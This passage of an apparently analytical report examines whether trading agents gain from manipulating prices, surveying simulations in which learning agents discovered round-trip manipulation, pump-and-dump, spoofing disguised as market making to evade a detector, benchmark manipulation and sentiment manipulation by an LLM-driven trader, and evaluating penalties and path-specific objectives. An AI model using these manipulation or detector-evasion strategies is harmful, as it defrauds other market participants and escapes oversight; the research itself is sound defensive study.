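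| Charge per unit traded that removes the profit | 0.00023 | 0.000028 |
| Charge per unit of peak price displacement that removes the profit | 0.71 | 0.12 |

A cap on holdings reduces the size of manipulation but does not remove the incentive. For small α, the gain α^1.1 is much larger than the cost α², so some profit remains however tight the cap is. With δ at 0.1, halving the largest holding leaves 73% of the profit, and cutting it to a tenth leaves 16%. At a tenth of the size, the trade earns more per unit (0.00046 instead of 0.00028) because it has less temporary impact.

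Raising the quadratic cost has a similar weakness. If κ rises by a factor of k, the best profit falls by a factor of

k^((1+δ)/(1−δ))

For δ = 0.1, a tenfold increase in κ cuts the profit by a factor of about 17, but no finite increase brings it to zero. The trader responds with smaller trades, for which the quadratic cost hardly matters. A designer who penalised the square of the agent's trading rate would get the same result. It would heavily discourage large honest orders but still leave a small manipulation worthwhile.

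A charge proportional to volume does remove the profit. If the trader pays c per unit bought or sold, a round trip of 2nα units costs 2ncα. As α falls, this cost shrinks more slowly than the gain, so trading less doesn't restore the profit. When n is 17, the profit disappears once c reaches 0.00023. A trader that bought for 20 steps and sold everything in the last one would still profit at that charge, so c must reach 0.00030 to stop every round trip of this type.

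Stopping traders who can vary their speed freely may require a higher charge. In the low-volatility simulations of Tsaknaki and colleagues, the best unrestricted schedule earned nearly twice as much as the best two-speed one. But a finite charge is still enough. A trader's holding in a round trip cannot exceed half the total volume traded, and spreading a given volume evenly over the 21 steps maximises the total price movement and minimises the temporary cost. The charge needed to stop any round trip in this model is therefore at most about 0.00084.

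The fourth limit is the closest to an impact penalty. It charges the trader r for each unit of the price's peak displacement, which is nθα^δ above the starting level and occurs when the trader stops buying. With δ at 0.1, r must reach about 0.71 to remove the profit for every n, though again this rate may not be enough for freer schedules. The charge works well against small manipulations because even tiny purchases move the price. Cutting α to a tenth reduces the gain from trading by 92%, but reduces the peak displacement, and therefore the charge, by only 21%.

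The four results follow from the powers of α. The gain grows as α^(1+δ), which lies between α and α². A charge that grows as α^δ or α outweighs the gain for small trades, and a cost that grows as α² outweighs it for large ones. A designer needs both to stop trades of every size. The charge on volume works partly because the market already imposes a quadratic cost. Without that cost, a large enough trade would still be profitable, and the designer would have to add a size cap.

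Curato and colleagues added a bid-ask spread, which works like a charge on volume, to their model of fading impact. A spread worth 10% of the impact cost of buying at an even pace raised the lowest expected cost they found from −0.0029 to 0.0059, and a spread worth 50% raised it to 0.026. The trader still sold a little between purchases, so the spread made buying costly again but did not remove transaction-triggered manipulation. Busseti and Lillo (2012), in *Calibration of optimal execution of financial transactions in the presence of transient market impact*, also found that the best schedule alternated between buying and selling without spreads and was more regular with them.

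The second remedy made very fast trading more expensive. It also eliminated negative costs when it was strong enough, but Curato and colleagues tested it only on an order for 10% of the market's volume. The extra cost shrinks faster than the gain as orders get smaller, so the expected cost would become negative again if the trader scaled the same bursts down far enough.

In real markets, the spread can be much larger than the possible gain from manipulation. Schneider and Lillo (2016), in *Cross-impact and no-dynamic-arbitrage*, studied 33 Italian government bonds, where trades in one bond move the prices of others. They proved that, if impact fades from a finite starting level, manipulation can be ruled out only if impact is symmetric, meaning that buying bond A moves the price of bond B as much as buying B moves the price of A. Otherwise a trader can profit, before paying the spread, by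 buying A while selling B, then buying B back, and finally selling A. In their weekly estimates, 16% of the 528 pairs violated symmetry at the 5% significance level, about three times as many as chance would produce. But for the six pairs with the most consistent violations, the gain was about 0.01% of the spread cost if the trader completed the three stages quickly, and about 0.5% if the trader stretched them over 100 market trades. Buying a single bond, holding it briefly and selling it would have gained about 0.1 basis points, against spread costs of more than 1 basis point.

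These findings suggest that a modest charge on volume would often be enough to remove the incentive to manipulate for an agent that trades only in the market. But a trader who posts offers and waits can earn the spread instead of paying it, so a designer who wants to rely on trading costs should charge the agent directly.

### What a square-root law changes

The value δ = 0.1 is far from most estimates. Curato and colleagues cite a study of New York stocks in which the exponent for single trades was 0.5 for small volumes and 0.2 for large ones, and estimates for metaorders cluster around 0.5. With δ at 0.5, the best profit in the two-speed formula is about 19 times smaller, and the two charges needed to remove it are six to eight times smaller. Raising the quadratic cost also reduces the profit much more, because a k-fold increase now divides it by k³. Part of the change depends on the units,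 because the calculation keeps θ fixed and a higher δ then reduces the impact of orders smaller than one unit. The ranking of the four limits stays the same for any δ between 0 and 1.

It is a bigger problem that the formula applies the exponent to each small order separately. If the agent buys Q units in n equal steps, the price rises by

nθ(Q/n)^δ = θ · n^(1−δ) · Q^δ

With δ at 0.5, splitting an order into four times as many pieces doubles its impact. The manipulation depends on this, since the trader buys in many pieces and sells in few. But Bouchaud and colleagues found that the average impact of real metaorders hardly depends on their speed. If that also holds for the round trip, the slow purchase and the fast sale should move the price by about the same amount, and the profit disappears.

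Guéant (2013), in *Permanent market impact can be nonlinear*, built a model with this property. Each small purchase has an effect proportional to its size, but the effect per share declines as the trader accumulates more. The price then depends only on the trader's total position, and the relationship can be a square root. Selling moves the price back down the same curve. As with linear impact, the trader buys and sells each share at the same price, so no round trip has a positive expected profit. This does not contradict Huberman and Stanzl's result, which assumes that a trade's impact does not depend on earlier trades.

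Order-book models give a similar result for impact that fades. Alfonsi, Fruth and Schied extended Obizhaeva and Wang's order book to nonlinear impact, making the price depend on how much of the book is currently missing. Gatheral compares this with the model in which exponential decay allows manipulation unless impact is linear. When impact follows a square root, the order-book model adds up the trades and then takes the square root, while the other model takes the square root of each trade and then adds up the results. Only the second method allows manipulation in this case. The model of Hey and colleagues described earlier also applies its impact function to a running total, and in their data from the firm CFM, the best-fitting function was close to a square root.

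All of this depends on how long past trades count toward the total that determines price impact. Suppose the pension fund's agent buys 400,000 shares in four blocks of 100,000, far enough apart that each counts as a new metaorder. Under the square-root law, each block raises the price by 10 cents, half as much as a single order for all 400,000 shares would. If all the impact is permanent, the price ends up 40 cents higher, and the agent pays an average of 21.7 cents a share above the starting price. It then sells everything as a single metaorder, which lowers the price by 20 cents, and receives an average of 26.7 cents a share above the starting price. The profit is 5 cents a share, or $20,000, before spreads and temporary costs.

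If a third of each block's impact fades before the next purchase, the four blocks only break even, but nine smaller ones would still earn about 6.7 cents a share. If most of the impact fades, the agent needs so many blocks that spreads and market risk would probably make the strategy pointless. Whether a patient agent could exploit its impact therefore depends on how much of it lasts, and estimates of that are uncertain.

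The evidence from Tokyo leaves a similar question open. If the double square-root law that Maitrier and colleagues found for individual orders held for every possible schedule, both γ and δ would be 0.5, exactly on Gatheral's boundary. At these values, Curato and colleagues found a lowest expected cost of 0.0003 when they divided the trading period into 100 intervals, and a negative cost, meaning an expected profit, with 150. But Maitrier and colleagues observed traders who were mostly either buying or selling, so their results may not hold for an agent that alternates between bursts of buying and slow selling.

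### When the agent has something else at stake

Everything so far assumes that the agent gains only from its trades. Suppose it also has a stake in the price, such as a contract that pays out according to the closing price. It can then profit from trades that lose money by themselves, even in a market without dynamic arbitrage.

In the pension fund example, suppose, as in the Almgren–Chriss example, that permanent impact is 50 cents per million shares and that buying Q million shares evenly over a day costs $125,000 × Q² in temporary impact. The agent buys Q million shares before the close and sells them the next day. Permanent impact cancels out over the round trip, so the trades lose $250,000 × Q². But if the agent's reward also includes a stake of another m million shares valued at the close, it gains $500,000 × mQ on them. The agent profits most when Q equals m, and that profit is $250,000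 × m², so it quadruples when the stake doubles.

A designer might add a penalty of λ million dollars per dollar of price displacement at the close. The agent's profit is then

profit = $500,000 × (m − λ)Q − $250,000 × Q²

The penalty has the same effect as reducing the agent's stake by λ million shares. If λ is at least m, the agent has no reason to push the price up. If λ is smaller, the agent manipulates as though it held only m − λ million shares.

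| Stake valued at the close | Profit without a penalty | Profit with a penalty of $1 million per dollar |
|---|---|---|
| 1 million shares | $250,000 | $0 |
| 2 million shares | $1 million | $250,000 |
| 4 million shares | $4 million | $2.25 million |

No fixed penalty therefore removes the incentive to manipulate for every stake. A charge on volume has the same problem. With a stake of two million shares, the charge needed to remove it would be 50 cents a share, or 1% of the price, on both purchases and sales, which would be very expensive for an honest trader.

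An outside stake is an even bigger problem when impact is concave. In the two-speed formula, suppose the agent also holds a contract that pays m for each unit the price has risen by the time it stops buying. The contract adds a gain of m · nθα^δ, which has the same form as the charge on peak displacement, so the charge needed to remove the profit rises from 0.71 to m + 0.71. If m is 10 and the charge stays at 0.71, the best profit is about 0.015, or 14 times what the agent could earn with no stake and no charge. No finite charge on volume removes this profit, because very small purchases move the price so much relative to their size.

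A position limit reduces the fund's stake in the closing price. If the designer limits that stake to one million shares, the $1 million penalty is enough to remove the incentive to manipulate. With a limit of 100,000 shares and no penalty, the best possible profit is $2,500, and trading costs of 2.5 cents a share remove it. The main advantage of a position limit over an impact penalty is that it reduces the gain from moving the price while leaving the agent free to place honest orders that happen to have impact. If the fund needs to hold two million shares, the designer could leave their closing value out of the agent's reward, which changes the agent's objective.

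However, the designer can limit only the stakes it knows about. An order in a dark pool, a trading venue that hides its orders, can act as a stake. Klöck and colleagues explain that dark pools usually take their prices from an exchange, so a trader can change what it pays in the pool by trading on the exchange. Suppose the pension fund's agent places its order to buy 400,000 shares in a dark pool, then sells 100,000 shares on the exchange, which lowers the price by 5 cents. If the dark-pool order then executes in full, the agent saves $20,000. It then buys back the 100,000 shares and loses about $2,500 to temporary impact.

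Klöck and colleagues show that three conditions are needed to rule out such strategies in every version of their model. Temporary impact on the exchange must not affect the dark-pool price. Every purchase in the pool must cost the trader the full price fall that the seller would otherwise have caused on the exchange. Orders in the pool must also carry an additional cost. Klöck and colleagues consider this combination rather unrealistic.

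A trader can also have a stake in an asset's price because of how people judge the trader, even without a contract tied to that price. In Makarov (2020), *Outsized Arbitrage*, a trader who cares about interim as well as long-term performance buys more of an asset it already owns. This props up the price and helps the trader get through a period of low valuations. An AI agent whose operators review its portfolio every month, and replace it after poor results, could have a similar incentive.

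Other traders' reactions can also make manipulation profitable. In *Price Manipulation with Positive Feedback Traders*, Ohashi (2011) studies a market where some people buy because the price has risen. A large speculator can push the price up and sell to them. Ohashi finds that a broad and plausible class of pricing rules cannot prevent this. The speculator needs no outside contract, so limiting its position in contracts would not prevent the manipulation. A designer would have to limit the speculator's holding of the asset itself, or make the charge on its trades large enough to cover what the followers are willing to pay.

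## Do learning agents discover manipulation by themselves?

The people who devised the manipulative schedules in the previous section knew exactly how their model market responded to trades. A reinforcement-learning agent starts without that knowledge. A designer can concentrate on side effects if such agents rarely discover manipulation, but has to remove any gain from manipulation before training begins if they discover it readily.

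Researchers have studied whether learning agents discover manipulation in simulated markets since at least 2015, and what their results show depends on how much of the manipulation they built in. *Learning Unfair Trading* (Martínez-Miranda, McBurney and Howard, 2015) built in nearly all of it. Its agent moves around a small grid, where each square stands for a level of portfolio growth and an obstacle stands for an asset that is hard to trade. The agent can choose ordinary purchases and sales, or ready-made manipulative ones that move the obstacle out of its way. It can learn that manipulation is profitable, but it doesn't have to work out how to manipulate. Later experiments left more for the agent to discover.

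### A round trip learned from 500 attempts

Tsaknaki and colleagues trained an agent in the market behind the two-speed formula, where a small order moves the price almost as far as a large one. In each episode the agent has 21 steps, can trade up to 15 units at each, and must end with no holding. It sees only its holding, the time step and the price. The learning algorithm, DDPG (deep deterministic policy gradient), uses two neural networks. One chooses the size of each trade, and the other predicts the resulting reward. Training adjusts the first network towards trades for which the second predicts a high reward, while random noise makes the agent try alternatives.

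At first the agent mixed purchases and sales. After 500 episodes it bought in each of the first 20 steps and sold everything in the last step. The researchers tested this strategy 1,000 times at each of three volatility levels. They compared it with a conventional approach, which is given the correct impact formula, estimates its constants from past orders and computes the best schedule for those estimates. The table gives the average cash from one round trip. Each p-value in brackets is the probability of an average at least that far from zero if the true expected profit were zero.

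| Strategy | Volatility 0.0168 | Volatility 0.0030 | Volatility 0.0020 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Learning agent, 500 episodes | 0.0011 (0.40) | 0.0005 (0.01) | 0.0005 (0.001) |
| Formula estimated from 500 orders | −0.5942 | −0.2562 | −0.1071 |
| Formula estimated from 5,000 orders | −0.4082 | 0.0001 | 0.0013 |
| Best two-speed schedule, constants known | 0.0032 (0.48) | 0.0014 (0.07) | 0.0013 (0.01) |

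At the middle volatility, the agent made a small profit that was probably not due to chance. With 500 orders to learn from, the conventional approach lost hundreds of times as much as the agent made, and with 5,000 it roughly broke even. The conventional approach beat the agent only in the calmest market, and only with 5,000 orders. (The paper's text attributes this win to the 500-order version, but its table shows that version losing money.) So a developer who searches an estimated model for profitable manipulation and finds none can't conclude that a learning agent will find none.

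At the highest volatility, the agent's profit was indistinguishable from zero, and the paper concludes that no method could identify the manipulation there. Its own figures suggest, however, that the agent learned the same strategy there as at the lower volatilities. The standard deviation of the agent's results is about 2.6 times the volatility at all three levels, which means that the agent held nearly the same position each time. If it bought evenly, it bought about 0.048 units a step, and the two-speed formula then gives an expected profit of 0.00045 at any volatility. Confirming such a small profit in the noisiest market would take about 37,000 test runs instead of 1,000. Correcting the excess noise described earlier would reduce this to about 1,700.

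However, the agent had less to discover than these results suggest. At each step, its reward is the price times the number of units it buys, minus the cost of temporary impact. This formula rewards buying whether or not buying moves the price. Tsaknaki and colleagues note that the formula determines the direction of the strategy, and when they reversed the sign of the first term, the agent sold first. The forced trade at the end then completes the round trip. In this market, any agent that buys evenly for 20 steps and then sells everything makes money on average, as long as it buys less than about 0.137 units a step. The agent therefore only had to learn to keep its trades small. This is still a real achievement, since the rules let it trade a hundred times as much.

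### Cycles in a simulated stock market

Other experiments add traders whom the agent might exploit. Tsaknaki and colleagues describe a 2020 experiment in which Mizuta placed a genetic algorithm in an artificial market with trend followers. The algorithm, which kept and varied the most successful strategies over many generations, discovered a pump and dump. Its purchases raised the price, which drew in the trend followers, and their buying raised the price further.

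Zhou, Chen and Wei (2026) ran a larger experiment of this kind in *Square-Root Price Impact Is Necessary for Endogenous Manipulation Cycles in Learning-Agent Markets*. Their market has 20,000 small investors, most of whom are more likely to buy if the price has risen over the past five days. The learner is a single institution that starts with capital worth a quarter of all freely traded shares. A neural network with 530 adjustable numbers sets how much the institution buys and sells each day. An evolutionary algorithm tested 40 versions of the network in each of 800 generations and favoured those with the highest portfolio return after 2,000 trading days.

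The winning network went through 8 to 11 similar cycles in that time. In a typical cycle, it bought heavily for about 26 days, pushed the price up for 38 days by buying and selling at the same time, sold over the next 130 days, and then waited 28 days. It returned 37.7% on average and made a profit in all 20 test runs. An institution that bought as fast as possible and never sold lost 33.4%, because the price fell back after its purchases had pushed it up.

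Some of this behaviour reflects how Zhou and colleagues set up the experiment. They built in the assumption that wash trading, or buying and selling at once, raises the price. But when they switched that effect off, the same network still earned 39.7%. The main text describes the reward as the final portfolio return, while the supplement also mentions a bonus for completing cycles. An agent retrained without the bonus still produced 6 to 11 cycles and earned more.

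The herding investors have little effect on the price swings. At the main settings, the institution's orders are about 140 times as large as the demand that herding creates. In a simplified set of equations for the same market, removing herding only reduced the swings from 2.27% to 2.17%. This is consistent with Gatheral's result that nonlinear impact allows manipulation if the impact fades exponentially. It does so here because each day the price closes about 1% of the gap between it and a fixed value. The institution may therefore be able to profit from its own impact without other investors following it.

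The fixed value also means that part of the agent's profit could come from honest value investing. The agent can see how far the price is from this value, so it could buy below it and sell above it. Zhou and colleagues compared the agent with five simple strategies, but none of these strategies used this information, so the comparison can't separate value investing from manipulation.

The claim in the paper's title comes from the simplified equations, in which self-sustaining cycles disappear when linear impact replaces square-root impact. The paper is inconsistent about how linear impact affects a market of small investors alone. According to the abstract and discussion, linear impact makes this market stable under all conditions, but according to a passage in the results, it makes the market unstable once herding is moderately strong. Switching to linear impact also changes the strength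 of impact. Because the impact constant stays the same, an order for a tenth of the usual daily volume moves the price by 0.25% under the square-root rule but by only 0.08% under the linear one. The cycles may therefore disappear partly because the agent has less influence.

A strategy can be profitable without producing sustained cycles. According to the equations, such cycles need capital of at least 1.3% of the value of the freely traded shares, yet agents with 1% also learned profitable strategies. The proofs of Huberman and Stanzl and of Gatheral, which apply to round trips in markets without followers, are still the better reason to expect linear impact to prevent manipulation.

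### Spoofing

In the experiments so far, the agent moves the price by trading. A trader can also move it with orders that never execute. For example, a trader who owns some shares can spoof the market by placing large bids just below the current price. Other traders see what looks like strong demand and raise their own bids. The trader then sells the shares at the higher price and cancels the large bids.

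Byrd (2022), in *Learning Not to Spoof*, tested whether an agent would learn to spoof from profit alone. The simulated market contained 1,000 traders who acted on their own estimates of the share's value, and ten fast traders who predicted price changes from the list of standing orders. The agent could buy immediately, place a bid slightly below the price, refresh its bids, cancel them, sell or do nothing. Its reward was its trading profit, minus a small fee for every message it sent to the exchange. It used Q-learning, which keeps a running estimate of the long-term reward for each action in each situation. After ten simulated days of training, it had learned to spoof. It made between about $24,000 and $121,000 a day, depending on the size of its bids. A similar agent that could not place or cancel bids made $405.

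Byrd did not tell the agent to spoof, but the set-up made spoofing easy to discover. The agent could keep its bids close to the price with a single action, "refresh the bids", and the experimenter chose their size. The agent's messages also reached the exchange hundreds of times faster than anyone else's, so it could usually cancel before someone accepted a bid. It still occasionally made very large losses, and Byrd suspects these happened when someone did accept a bid.

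*The Agentic Regulator* (Kurshan, Balch and Byrd, 2025) describes another research group's model that also learned to spoof, in a different simulated market. The model learned to disguise its orders as market making, the legitimate business of offering to buy and sell at the same time.

The US Commodity Exchange Act prohibits spoofing, which it defines as "bidding or offering with the intent to cancel the ...". According to Byrd, the regulator's guidance adds that reckless trading does not count as spoofing. A developer who asks an agent only to make a profit, and doesn't know that it has learned to spoof, may therefore not break this rule. A similar difficulty arises with other trading rules. In *AI-Powered Trading, Algorithmic Collusion, and Price Efficiency* (Dou, Goldstein and Ji, 2025), learning traders sustain collusive profits without agreement, communication or intent.

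An impact penalty does not depend on intent, which is an advantage here, but it discourages spoofing only if the impact model includes the orders that the agent places and cancels. Suppose that the pension fund's agent has 10,000 shares to sell. It displays bids for 400,000 shares, other traders raise the price by 10 cents, and the agent sells its shares and cancels the bids. It gains $1,000. A charge on volume would not discourage this, because the agent trades 10,000 shares with or without the false bids. A penalty on predicted price impact has the same flaw if the designer predicts impact from completed trades, as most of the models in this report do.

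### Penalising what a recogniser detects

Byrd's remedy is to penalise the pattern of behaviour instead of its effect. Byrd first trained a recogniser, a neural network that scores from 0 to 1 how closely a trader's last 20 actions resemble spoofing. The training data came from simulations with a hand-written spoofing program. For each action, the recogniser uses only whether the trader placed or cancelled an order and whether that order was to buy or sell. On about 522,000 sequences that were not in its training data, it raised 36 false alarms and missed one case of spoofing.

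In the first version of the remedy, the recogniser reduces the reward when the agent sells at a profit:

new reward = profit × (1 − recogniser's score)

In the second version, before the agent chooses, the program adds each possible action to the agent's recent history and makes that action less attractive if the resulting sequence resembles spoofing. The results, averaged per simulated day, were as follows.

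| Trader | Profit | Recogniser's score | Result for traders who read the order book |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed honest strategy | $517 | 0.000 | −$1,654 |
| Learner that cannot place or cancel bids | $405 | 0.000 | −$1,776 |
| Unrestricted learner | $61,764 | 0.755 | −$756,587 |
| Learner with reduced reward | $19,987 | 0.072 | −$86,130 |
| Learner with adjusted choices | $21,871 | 0.043 | −$83,964 |

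Both versions lowered the recogniser's score by a factor of at least ten. They also left the agent with about a third of the profit that the unrestricted learner made with bids for 2,500 shares. With bids for 1,500 shares, the unrestricted learner made about twice as much. Byrd concludes that the agents learned not to spoof.

This conclusion relies on the recogniser to both train and judge the agents, as Byrd acknowledges. The other columns give some independent evidence that is less reassuring. The penalised agents still made about 40 times as much as the honest strategy, and the traders who read the order book still lost about 50 times as much as they did when the agent traded honestly. These losses suggest that the agents still used their bids to mislead them, in patterns that the recogniser scores as normal. Some of those patterns could be legal. A large bid that the agent is willing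 to have filled is not spoofing, but it can raise the price just as much as a false one. An impact penalty would treat the two bids alike, while a recogniser trained on spoofing is supposed to distinguish them.

The reward formula is also weak because it multiplies profit by a number between 0 and 1, which can shrink the profit but can't turn it into a loss. If a day of spoofing earns $61,764 and the recogniser gives every sale a score of 0.9, the agent still receives $6,176, twelve times what the honest strategy earns. Honest trading would earn more only if the score exceeded 0.99. A designer could correct this by subtracting a fixed fine whenever the score is high, so that detected spoofing loses money.

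If a recogniser never changes, an agent has time to learn what it misses. The other research group whose work Kurshan and colleagues review set the spoofing model against a second network that tried to detect it. To avoid detection, the model eventually had to become an honest market maker. Kurshan and colleagues recommend placing both kinds of detector beside trading agents, though one of these three researchers developed the recogniser described above. Any detector of this sort needs examples of the behaviour it should find, so it can't protect against a form of manipulation that nobody has thought of. That gap was the original reason for penalising impact in general.

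### Manipulating a benchmark

A benchmark is a published number, such as an average price or interest rate, that many contracts use to calculate payments. In *An Agent-Based Model of Financial Benchmark Manipulation*, Shearer, Rauterberg and Wellman (2019) simulated a market in which one trader, the manipulator, has a stake in the benchmark, much like the pension fund whose shares are valued at the close. The other ten traders have no such stake. The benchmark is the average price of all trades, weighted by volume. The manipulator can hold at most 10 units of the asset, but its outside contracts pay as if it held 40.

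The manipulator in this experiment follows an ordinary trading rule and shifts its offers by a fixed amount in the direction that helps its contracts, so it does not learn how to manipulate. The researchers let it choose among five amounts, including zero, and looked for combinations of strategies in which no trader would gain by switching to another. In every market they studied, they found such a combination in which the manipulator shifted its offers by 2,500, or 2.5% of the asset's average value. It lost money on its trades but gained more than that through the benchmark. The other traders gained overall, because the manipulator traded with them at prices that favoured them. People outside the market who held the opposite side of the manipulator's contracts lost money.

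*Learning to Manipulate a Financial Benchmark* (Shearer and Rauterberg, 2022) added manipulators trained by deep reinforcement learning and reported the same overall pattern of gains and losses. In the previous section's terms, an impact penalty would have to be at least 40 per unit the agent moves the benchmark. A penalty based on harm to the other traders would fail, because they are better off as a group. An auditor who looked only at the agent's trading account would see a loss.

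### Would agents learn this in a real market?

These experiments suggest that an agent does not need instructions to manipulate a market. Evolutionary search, Q-learning and deep reinforcement learning each led to manipulation of some kind, often with small networks and little information about the market. But all the experiments were simulations, so they are weak evidence about how often agents would manipulate real markets or how much they would earn from it.

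One reason is that the victims don't learn. In Byrd's market, the traders who read the order book lose heavily when the unrestricted agent spoofs, mostly to other traders rather than to the agent, but they keep following the same rule. A real firm would change its strategy or stop trading. When Cheridito and colleagues let market makers adapt, the traders with predictable schedules suffered. Zhou and colleagues' small investors don't adapt either, though the agent hardly depends on them.

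Most of the experiments also have a single learner. Gufler, Sangiorgi and Tarantino (2025), in *(Deep) Learning to Trade*, trained AI investors in a market where their trades affect prices. The investors behaved much like a fully informed, rational trader, but fell well short of that standard when many learned at once, because each one's trial trades added noise to the prices the others were learning from. Such noise could also make manipulation harder to discover.

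Learning in a real market would also be expensive, since the agent would pay for its early mistakes. Developers can avoid this cost by training agents in a simulator first, but the agents may learn manipulation there that the developers never intended. For example, the environment of de Witt and Pakkanen combines roughly square-root impact with exponential decay. Gatheral's result implies that profitable round trips would be available there to an agent that could both buy and sell freely. If these trades aren't profitable in the real market, an agent that learned them would lose money after deployment, but it could still disturb prices until somebody stopped it.

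*Can Algorithms Learn to Manipulate the Order Book in Electronic Markets?* (Cartea, 2023) has the closest link to real trading data. It uses a simple model of the order book to derive conditions under which a learning algorithm will come to spoof. These conditions depend on a few quantities that are easy to estimate, and in Nasdaq data they were favourable to spoofing. This does not show that any algorithm has learned to spoof on Nasdaq, and the model leaves out some things that might prevent it, such as the exchange's surveillance.

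Agents built on language models may have less to discover, since their training text probably includes descriptions of pump-and-dump schemes and spoofing. Researchers have begun to combine such models with learning traders. In *Exploring Sentiment Manipulation by LLM-Enabled Intelligent Trading Agents* (Byrd, 2025), a reinforcement-learning trader controls a language model that writes posts for other traders to read, and it learns to increase its profit by manipulating the posts' sentiment.

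## Can an agent be trained to gain nothing from moving the price?

A designer can calculate the agent's reward to exclude any gain from manipulation, instead of adding a penalty to outweigh that gain. Taylor (2016) formalised an early version of this idea, which came from Chris Olah, in *Maximizing a quantity while ignoring effect through some channel*. In Taylor's example, an AI maximises its reward but ignores any effect its actions have on the program that computes the reward, so it has no reason to rewrite that program. To do the same with a share price, a designer first has to work out how the reward depends on the price.

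### Finding the incentive in a diagram

A causal influence diagram maps a decision problem, with nodes for the agent's decision, its reward and everything else that matters, and arrows from causes to effects. In *The Incentives that Shape Behaviour* (2020), Carey, Langlois and colleagues used these diagrams to define which variables an agent has an incentive to control through its decision. In earlier work, an agent had such an incentive if it would benefit from being able to set the variable at will. By that standard, a chess program always has an incentive to make its opponent resign immediately, although it has no way to do so. The new definition counts only influence that the agent has. Everitt, Carey and colleagues developed the definition further in *Agent Incentives* (2021) and called this kind of incentive an instrumental control incentive.

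An agent has such an incentive on a variable X if, whichever optimal policy it follows, there is some alternative decision d for which

expected reward, with X as it would have been under d ≠ expected reward

Only X and its consequences change in this comparison. The pension fund's agent has two million shares valued at the close. If the closing price were what it would have been without the agent's purchases, the agent's reward would fall by $400,000, so it has an instrumental control incentive on the closing price. If other buyers spent what they would have spent without the agent's purchases, its reward would not change, so it has no such incentive on their spending.

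A designer can often see this from the diagram without calculating anything, because an incentive on X is possible only if a path of arrows leads from the decision through X to the reward.

| Variable | Do the agent's orders affect it? | Does it affect the reward? | Is an incentive possible? |
|---|---|---|---|
| News about the company | No | Yes | No |
| Amount other buyers spend | Yes | No | No |
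| Closing price used to value the old holding | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Prices the agent itself pays | Yes | Yes | Yes |

The agent can have an incentive only if there is a path, and even then it may have none, because the effects along the path might be zero or cancel out. The test also can't distinguish good incentives from bad ones. The last two rows get the same answer, but one incentive might lead the agent to inflate the close, while the other leads it to spread out its purchases to avoid overpaying, and a designer who cuts every path through the price removes both.

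In *The Reasons that Agents Act*, Ward, MacDermott and colleagues (2024) connect this test to intention. Roughly, an agent intends an outcome if it would be just as happy with a different action that guaranteed the same outcome. In their example, Bob burns down his garage for the insurance money and destroys Alice's car in the process. He intends to get the money, because he would leave the garage alone if the insurer paid him anyway. He does not intend to destroy the car, because he would still burn down the garage if he knew the car would be destroyed anyway. Ward and colleagues prove that an agent can intend an outcome only if the diagram has the same kind of path, from the decision through the outcome to the reward.

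They also propose testing an agent's behaviour by fixing the outcome and seeing whether the agent acts differently. A designer could run the fund's agent in a simulator that holds the closing price at the level the agent's purchases had produced. If the agent then stopped buying shares beyond its order, it had probably bought them to raise the close. But the test can mislead. GPT-4 translated French instructions for making an explosive, but refused when the user added that they already knew how to make it. Taken literally, the test implies that GPT-4 had translated the instructions to teach the user how to make the explosive.

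### How a path-specific objective works

Farquhar, Carey and Everitt's path-specific objective cuts the path. The designer first divides the environment into a delicate part, Z, and a robust part, S. Farquhar and colleagues give several reasons why a reward for Z may be hard to write. Ranking the possible outcomes might be unethical, as with people's political views, or the designer may not trust their own ranking. The agent might be able to disable whatever enforces the reward. The law might forbid the reward, as with market prices. Or the designer may want to keep roles separate, as when judges must apply the law without regard to politics.

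It isn't enough to leave Z out of the reward formula. A recommender system that earns reward only for clicks still gains from changing its users' tastes, because their tastes affect what they click on. The designer therefore chooses a default action and predicts the course Z would take if the agent took it. Each action the agent considers is then worth

score = reward if the agent takes this action and Z takes its default course

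S still responds to the action as usual. In the diagram, this cuts the arrows to Z from both the agent's actions and S, since the agent could otherwise influence Z through S. Farquhar and colleagues prove that the agent then has no instrumental control incentive on Z. The agent still observes the real Z and can react to it.

They suggest three ways to predict the default course. The right-hand column applies them to a share price.

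| Method | Prediction | Example for a share price |
|---|---|---|
| Policy baseline | What would happen under a trusted default policy | Simulate the market without the agent's trades |
| State baseline | What usually happens, according to a simple rule | Assume the share moves in line with a market index |
| Fixed state | No change | Keep the price at its current level |

Farquhar and colleagues consider the policy baseline the most principled, but it requires a good model of the whole system. The other baselines are rougher. With a fixed price, an agent whose job is to pick shares that will rise would earn nothing for picking well. An index rule would let the agent earn reward for general market movements but not for news about one company. The prediction also must not depend on the agent's current action, even indirectly, so an index rule brings back some of the incentive to move the price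 if the agent's orders can move the index.

The objective also combines events that can never happen together, since S follows from one action and Z from another. Suppose an action changes S, and S then affects the reward both directly and by changing Z later. The objective includes only the direct effect. An experimenter can set S to either value, but can't make the reward respond to one value while Z responds to the other, so experiments alone cannot identify the objective beyond a single time step.

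In a simulator, the designer can calculate it anyway by running the default course and copying Z into a second run. In a real market, the designer has to make assumptions. Suppose the agent's purchases have raised the price from $50 to $50.20, and it has an unfilled bid at $50.10. At the unaffected price of $50, the bid would have executed at once. The agent would then have owned more shares and might have traded differently for the rest of the day, but the designer can't learn how from trading records.

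### A blocked path and a recommender

Farquhar and colleagues tested their method on two small problems. In one, an agent tries to reach an ice cream before it melts. The long way round earns 1 point. The short way earns 10, but a person is standing on the path, and the agent can push them into the river. An ordinary agent pushes the person in and takes the short way. It earns 10 points, but on a hidden score that deducts 11 points for the push, it gets −1. A penalty would have to exceed 9 points to stop the agent from pushing.

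The path-specific agent needs no such number. It calculates its reward as though the person will stay on the path, so pushing them appears useless and the agent goes the long way for 1 point. If the person is already in the river for some other reason, the agent takes the short way.

This flexibility mattered when the researchers made the agent act at random 10% of the time, because it then sometimes pushed the person in by accident and took the short way afterwards. It averaged 1.43 points, or 0.9 on the hidden score, which implies an accidental push in about 5% of episodes. Farquhar and colleagues often regard such adaptation as desirable, since the agent did not plan to benefit. The equivalent in a market is more troubling, because an agent that has raised the price by honest buying, and expects the rise to fade, could sell to other people before the price falls back.

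The other experiment used a simulation by Krueger, Maharaj and Leike, in which recommender systems choose among ten types of article for ten types of user. A system earns 1 point per click. Users who click become more likely to return, and all users become slightly more interested in whatever the system shows them. Every ten steps, the training program replaces the worst-scoring systems with copies of the best. This favours systems whose users have become easier to predict.

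Farquhar and colleagues treated users' preferences as delicate and their loyalty as robust, because they thought a recommender may win loyal users by serving them well but should not try to change their tastes. They calculated the scores for copying as though preferences had followed their default course. The policy baseline used the preferences users would have had after random recommendations, the state baseline made each user's favourite topic slightly more popular at every step, and the fixed state kept the original preferences.

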